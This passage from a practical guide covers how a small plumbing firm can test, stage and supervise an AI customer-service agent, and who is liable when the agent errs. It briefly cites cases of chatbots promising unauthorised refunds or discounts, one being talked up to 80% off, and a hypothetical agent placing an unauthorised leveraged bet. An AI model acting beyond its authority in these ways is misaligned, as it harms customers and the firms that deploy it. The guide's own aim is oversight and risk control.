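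n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is about 1.4. A majority vote of the three was right 93% of the time, hardly better than a single judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also found that combining different model families reduces the correlation but doesn't remove the blind spot. No model will flag a missing discount if nobody has written the discount down.

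Staff time spent on false alarms can cost more than the reviewing model itself. Suppose the model catches 78% of errors and wrongly flags 22% of good replies, roughly matching the scores above. If 20 of 1,000 replies a month are wrong, it will flag about 16 bad replies and 216 good ones. A person would need over 15 hours a month to check those flags, compared with 67 hours to check every reply. An owner might use a second model in the first weeks, when errors are more common, and drop it later if most flags turn out to be false.

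### Writing tests from past jobs

Before anyone builds the agent, the owner can write tests for it from the firm's past work. She takes every twentieth enquiry from the last 1,000, which gives her 50 typical cases, and writes the correct reply to each. She then adds ten difficult cases, such as a tap repair for the landlord, a quote for gas work, a message that asks for both a refund and a booking, and a request for a day with more than 25 visits. At three minutes each, the 60 cases take three hours.

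Writing the answers first stops a plausible reply from influencing what she considers correct. It also gives her tests that don't repeat the coding agent's misunderstandings. Reviewing old jobs will remind her of unwritten rules, which she can add to the specification or use to answer the coding agent's questions. Of the 20 experienced teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, five had built their own test sets, and four of those drew on similar existing data, such as logs and support tickets.

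The coding agent should see the written rules and perhaps a few of the difficult cases, but not the 50 typical ones. In AgentSWE, new agents that did very well on practice cases mostly failed hidden ones. Once someone has adjusted the agent until it passes all 50, those cases are no longer a fair test, and the owner needs new ones to estimate its error rate. The old ones are still useful for checking that a later change hasn't broken anything.

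### What a clean test proves

An agent with error rate e gets n separate cases right with probability (1 − e)^n. If it passes all of them, the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 cases, this gives 5.8%. An agent with a higher error rate would pass all 50 less than 5% of the time.

| Cases passed without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance that an agent with a 2% error rate passes them all |
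|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

For larger tests, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. The last row also shows that the owner has to check 299 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects one request in a hundred. If she finds one error in 50 cases, the true rate could be as high as 9.1%.

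These figures are valid only if the cases are a random selection of the firm's work. Ten difficult cases can reveal a fault, but they can't show how often the agent makes errors in its usual work. Running the same 50 cases three times shows whether the agent is consistent, but the sample is still 50 cases, not 150.

The calculation also assumes that the person checking notices every error. If she notices 80% of them, 100 replies that look correct are consistent with an error rate of up to 3.7%. If she notices 40%, the limit is 7.4%.

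### Staged release

A firm can collect more evidence by giving the agent independence in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

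Accounts differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians approve each of the first prescriptions, that second-stage reviews happen at least weekly, and that the later sample is 10% of prescriptions each month. Physicians will also review every case involving a side effect or a handover.

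Moving to the next stage requires at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm and written approval from the state. Even as review decreases, the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

If the first 100 cases cause no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 3%. After 500 cases without serious harm, it could still be 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. The first stages are good at finding common faults, but starting with a low-risk treatment is the main protection against rare harm.

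Utah's earlier Doctronic pilot shows why the standard for moving to the next stage needs a clear definition. The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Under a 95% rule like Nolla's, the system would pass only by the second count. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage.

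The plumbing company should count each kind of request separately. If 2% of its requests involve gas, there is about a 13% chance that none of the first 100 will. The company could then check 100 good replies about taps and bookings without learning how the agent handles gas.

### A full arrangement for the plumbing company

The company receives about 230 requests a week. Suppose it hands 23 to staff, requires approval for another 23 that involve gas, refunds or the landlord, and lets the agent handle the other 184. It could introduce the agent as follows:

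1. The owner writes the 60 test cases, and someone sets the access limits and the nightly backup.
2. For two weeks, the agent only drafts replies. A member of staff approves each one, which takes about 14 hours a week.
3. For the next two weeks, the agent sends ordinary replies itself, and someone reads them all the same day. The other 23 still need approval.
4. After that, staff read a random sample of the ordinary replies.

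If an error turns up at any stage, the owner has it fixed and moves that kind of request back to the draft stage. From the fifth week, the checks would take about four hours a week.

| Weekly task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Approve 23 requests about gas, refunds or the landlord, at 4 minutes each | 92 |
| Read 20 randomly chosen replies, at 4 minutes each | 80 |
| Compare payments and completed visits with the price list | 30 |
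| Update prices and rules, then rerun the test cases | 45 |
| Check the backup, including time for an occasional test restore | 5 |
| Total | 252, or 4.2 hours |

At $30 an hour, this costs $126 a week. Staff also spend 4.6 hours on the requests the agent hands over. Doing everything by hand would take 46 hours, so the company still saves about 37 hours a week.

The costs in the earlier example support treating the two groups differently. An ordinary error costs $50 if staff miss it and $10 to repair if they catch it, so each catch saves $40. If a $2 check catches 80% of errors, checking every ordinary reply is worthwhile only if more than about 6% of them are wrong (2 / (0.8 × 40) = 6.25%). A hundred clean replies are enough to make an error rate that high unlikely. Errors about refunds or gas cost $3,550 on average, so checking those requests is worthwhile unless the error rate is below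 about 0.07%. Showing that the rate is that low would take at least 4,200 clean cases, or three and a half years at 100 a month, so the owner should keep approving them.

The sample mainly protects against errors that repeat. The company does about nine tap repairs a week. If the agent starts quoting an old price, the first week's sample has roughly a 65% chance of including one of those quotes, and the chance rises to 99% within a month. If the reader overlooks it, the error may still show up in the comparison with bank payments.

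After changing the agent, the owner should rerun all the tests, not just the landlord's, because a new rule meant to give the landlord his discount might also give it to his tenants. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic ran old and new versions of its research agent side by side and gradually moved users to the new one. The plumbing company can have the agent go back to writing drafts for a day or two after a major change.

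### Vendor defaults, a consultant or no agent

The cheapest option is to rely on the vendor's default settings. These can include useful protections, such as the approvals in Anthropic's package for small firms and Zapier's pause after 75 tasks. But the vendor doesn't know about the landlord's discount, and several GP surgeries didn't realise they could change how callers reached a person. Vendors may also change a product after a customer has tested it. TechTarget reports that Stanford health policy researcher Michelle Mello raised this concern about Utah's pilots, since later changes may get less scrutiny than the original system. An owner who relies on defaults should at least run her tests before launch and after each major update.

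A consultant is most useful for one-time work that the owner can't easily judge, such as narrowing permissions, separating test data from live data and confirming that a backup works. Two days at $800 a day would cost $1,600, compared with about $6,550 a year for the weekly checks. The consultant can't replace those checks, because it's the owner and her staff who know which replies are wrong. Before leaving, the consultant should show them how to run the tests, restore a backup and turn the agent off.

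Some firms would do better without an agent. In the arrangement above, comparing payments, updating rules and checking backups take 80 minutes a week, even when there are few requests. A firm would need about 35 requests a month to recover that time, and more to cover setup and any subscription. With 100 requests a month, it would save about 11 hours. A published price list and an online booking form might save most of that time with much less to supervise, though customers who call after hours with an unusual problem would still have to wait for a person.

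## Who is responsible when the agent is wrong

Some errors will get past any checks a small firm can afford. Suppose a new customer writes to the twelve-person plumbing company at six in the evening about a dripping tap. A visit that night costs $240, and one the next morning costs $140. The agent tells him that new customers are refunded the $100 difference, a refund the company has never offered. He books the evening visit, pays, and asks for the $100. The owner needs to know whether she owes him the money and whether she can recover it from anyone else.

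### When the promise binds the firm

A business owner would probably have to pay for her agent's mistake. The best-known decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within a week of booking the first flight. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

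The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. For that claim, a customer has to show that the company owed him a duty of care and carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, so the link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

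The plumbing company's customer could make much the same claim. He relied on the agent's answer, would otherwise have waited until morning, and lost $100. A correct price list elsewhere on the company's website would be a weak defence.

*Moffatt* has limited authority because, as Business Law Today points out, a tribunal decided it rather than a court. Air Canada also gave no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The decision therefore does not settle what counts as reasonable care in running a chatbot, or whether a contract term could protect a firm. An owner who had tested her agent and kept records might be able to show she was careful.

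Taking care helps the owner less if the promise became part of a contract. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer. Under section 14 of that Act, an automated program can form a contract with a person. Two programs can also form one "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*. The owner therefore can't escape the promise just because nobody at the company read it. The Act leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law.

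Section 10 deals with mistakes, but it mainly protects customers. If a customer orders 11 radiator valves instead of one, and the agent gives him no chance to correct the order, he can cancel it, as long as he tells the company promptly, returns anything it sent, and hasn't benefited from the order. The company can avoid this problem by having the agent ask customers to confirm each order.

The company has no similar right when its own agent makes the mistake. It has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps only if the customer had reason to know of the error or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. A customer quoted $14 for a boiler should suspect an error, but a refund for new customers sounds like an ordinary promotion.

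Whether an agent can speak for the company also depends on what the customer could reasonably believe. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) compares a chatbot to a vending machine and says it can bind the company if customers reasonably understand that the company authorised it to make deals. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a harder case, known only from a social media post. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small UK firm's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds. The firm cancelled the order. After pushing that long for a discount, the customer would find it harder to claim that he thought the firm had approved it.

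The customer would have a much weaker claim if the agent had promised the $100 after the visit, because he would have given nothing in return and would not have relied on the promise when booking. The type of claim can also change the amount. If the agent had promised before the visit to refund the whole $240, the customer could claim $240 under a contract, but probably only $100 for misrepresentation, because that is what he lost by not waiting until morning.

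Many such disputes will never reach a court. A chatbot at a Toronto BMW dealership offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car, and a salesperson then withdrew the offer. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, published by the car dealers' association UCDA, argues that no contract existed because the customer had made a higher counteroffer, which legally rejects the original offer. But according to The Autopian, the customer says the chatbot answered his counteroffer of C$28,000 with "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come in that afternoon to "lock in" the deal, which would make the dealer's legal position less certain. The dealership honoured the chatbot's offer anyway because of the bad publicity. The plumbing company would have even less reason to go to court over $100.

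### Newer rulings in Germany and China

A German court has taken a similar view to the tribunal in *Moffatt*. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that on June 9, 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" under the plumbing agent's messages may therefore give the company little protection, at least in Germany.

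The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay him ¥100,000 if its answer was wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court dismissed his claim against the company that ran the chatbot. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise and that the company had not authorised the chatbot to make promises on its behalf.

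That ruling would be of limited help to the plumbing company. The user in that case had asked a general chatbot about a campus that the chatbot's provider did not run. The plumbing company set up its agent to discuss prices and refunds with its own customers, so a customer could more easily argue that the company had authorised the agent to speak for it.

### Recovering the loss from a vendor or consultant

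Once the owner has paid the customer, she could try to recover the money from whoever supplied the agent. Her chances depend mostly on the contract. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and limit the vendor's liability, often to the fees the buyer paid over the previous year. Contracts for AI products often also make the buyer responsible for checking the output. Investors who let AI trade in their brokerage accounts are in a similar position. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, every provider agrees that the user bears the losses if the agent makes a mistake.

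If the plumbing company pays $100 a month for its agent and the contract caps liability at twelve months of fees, the company could recover at most $1,200, even if a deleted database cost it $20,000. A duty to check the agent's output would make even that amount harder to recover, because the agent sends ordinary replies before anyone reads them.

A consultant who built the agent may be easier to hold responsible. If the written specification included a rule that the agent must never offer refunds, the owner can show that the consultant did not deliver what they agreed. Otherwise, the consultant can reply that nobody told him the rule. The specification, the test results and the record of the conversation are useful evidence as well as safeguards. If the owner used a coding agent instead of a consultant, she has only the AI company's standard terms to rely on.

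A firm or its customer might also argue that an AI developer owes them a duty of care even without a contract. Meghan Bridges, a Canadian litigation lawyer, calls this "the big unanswered question" in National Magazine. A firm sued by a customer could bring the developer into the case and try to pass on the loss. This could be worthwhile for a large claim, but an hour with a lawyer would probably cost more than the plumbing company's $100.

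### Payments made by mistake

If the agent refunds $1,000 instead of $100, the company can ask the customer to return the extra $900. The law generally requires people to give back money they received by mistake. An honest supplier who is paid twice will probably credit the next invoice, but a criminal who sent a false invoice will be much harder to find.

The bank may not help either, because it can argue that the company authorised the payment by giving the agent access to its account. The main US federal protections against unauthorised electronic transfers cover only consumer accounts.

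Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars. It makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything, and nobody has to repay the owner. He reports that some researchers consider this gap in liability the main weakness of an economy that uses agents. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, still described the legal protections for purchases by agents as "murky" in October. Limits on each payment and on the daily total are therefore more dependable than trying to recover the money afterwards.

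### AI laws that apply to users

Laws written specifically for AI mostly set duties that regulators enforce, rather than rules for who owes the customer $100. Few of those duties apply to an agent that books plumbing visits.

The EU AI Act distinguishes deployers, who use an AI system in their work, from providers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A plumbing company in Dublin that subscribes to a ready-made agent is a deployer. If the company has a coding agent build one and runs it under the company's name, the company may count as a provider and have more duties.

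An EU regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed several of these duties, as Cooley explains.

| Duty | Applies from | Effect on the Dublin company |
|---|---|---|
| Take steps to ensure that staff understand the AI they use | February 2, 2025 | Applies, though brief training may be enough |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 | Falls on the provider, which could be the company if it had the agent built |
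| Meet the rules for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants | December 2, 2027 | Applies only if it uses AI for such a purpose |
| Meet the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Unlikely to apply |

The dates for high-risk AI come from Data Protection Report (2026), and the date for transparency comes from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. According to A&O Shearman (2026), the duty to train staff is now an obligation of means, which means the company has to make a reasonable effort but does not have to guarantee that everyone reaches a set standard.

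The EU AI Act has no general exemption for small firms. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment eased requirements for certain categories of business, and the Act also sets lower maximum fines for small companies. But even the smallest firm that deploys a high-risk system will have to assign someone competent to oversee it.

In the US, the rules vary by state. Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about a person, in areas including employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care (Data Privacy + Security Insider,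 2026). An agent that ranks applicants for a plumber's job is probably covered, but one that only quotes for tap repairs is not.

Accounts differ on whether the Colorado law exempts small firms. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports that the law has no exemption for small businesses that use AI. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports a conditional exemption for employers with 40 or fewer staff and advises readers to check the final text. A twelve-person company would be safer assuming it must comply.

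California's new law on AI customer service leaves out small firms, so it won't protect the plumbing company's customers. From January 1, 2027, companies with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or arrange a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). They face fines of up to $5,000 per violation.

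General consumer law is more likely to affect the plumbing company. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and Revision Legal argues that a chatbot's misleading statement is no different from an employee's. The commission is unlikely to be interested in one invented refund, but an agent that regularly promised refunds the company refused to pay would be a more serious problem, especially if the owner knew.

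### What insurance covers

Insurance is most useful for the rare losses that could close the firm. A policy with a $1,000 deductible would pay nothing towards a $100 refund, but it could cut the firm's share of a covered $20,000 loss to $1,000.

Different policies cover different errors. Insure Your Agent's *When your AI agent makes a financial mistake* gives three examples, each with different legal and insurance consequences: an agent publishes a price that is off by 90%, quotes the wrong interest rate, or submits an unauthorised purchase order.

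If the plumbing company's agent filed a report of a gas smell as a routine enquiry and someone was injured, general liability insurance might cover the injury. Professional liability insurance is more likely to cover a customer's financial losses from bad advice. A cyber policy might pay to restore deleted records, but some policies cover attacks but not mistakes by the firm's own software. None of these policies normally pays for work that the company priced too low.

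Insurers have also begun to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Two plumbing companies with similar policies could therefore have different cover. Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a specialist policy with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. An owner should tell her insurer what the agent does and ask for written confirmation of what the policy covers.

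### Whether vendors should bear more of the loss

The main argument for holding the deploying firm liable is that it chose to use the agent, benefits from it and decides what it may do. Heaton reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an AI agent acts for the organisation that deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so it should not escape liability by using software. If the plumbing company could blame the agent, the customer would lose $100 through no fault of his own, and the owner would have less reason to test the agent.

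Liability also encourages firms to keep evidence of their precautions. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as a sign of inadequate safeguards. An owner with test results, access limits and a record of her weekly checks would be better able to show that her safeguards were adequate.

The objection is that the firm may be least able to prevent the fault. The owner can't retrain the model, inspect the vendor's code or negotiate a $100-a-month contract. Some problems are also beyond any one firm's control. Reid and colleagues point out that failures can arise from the interaction between agents from different organisations, which could happen if the plumbing company's agent ordered parts from a supplier's agent.

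Many legal scholars argue that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose 5,000 firms use the same agent builder, and a fault in it leads agents to invent refunds that cost each firm $600 a year, or $3 million in total. If each firm spent five hours at $30 an hour guarding against the fault, they would spend $750,000 in total, whereas the vendor could fix it once for $100,000. Making the vendor liable would give it a strong reason to do so. Otherwise, it might wait until enough customers complained or left.

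Vendors can reply that they don't know how each firm uses their tools. To stop an agent from missing a landlord's discount, the vendor would have to learn the unwritten rules of 5,000 businesses, while the plumbing company's owner only has to write down her own. A vendor that had to pay for such errors would probably raise its prices or ban uses such as refunds and gas enquiries. Firms might also take less care if someone else paid for their mistakes. This reply is stronger for a company that supplies only the model than for one that runs the whole agent and stores its conversations.

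Who is responsible depends on the error. The owner is better placed to prevent a missed discount, and a hosting company is better placed to prevent a single command from erasing both a database and its backups. Responsibility for an invented refund is less clear, because a better model might not have offered it, but the owner could also have blocked the agent from discussing refunds.

Chinese courts already consider whether the AI company was at fault. As Liang explains, errors alone don't make the company liable, but a failure to warn users or take reasonable technical precautions can. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, go further by treating software as a product and making its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But they protect people who suffer injury or damage to their private property, so they would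 not help a plumbing company recover a refund.

One compromise is for the firm to pay the customer and then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor's software caused the error. The customer would not have to work out who was at fault. This would help with large losses only if vendors accepted liability above a year's fees for faults they could have prevented. Vendors would also have to share their records, because a small firm often can't prove what went wrong without them.
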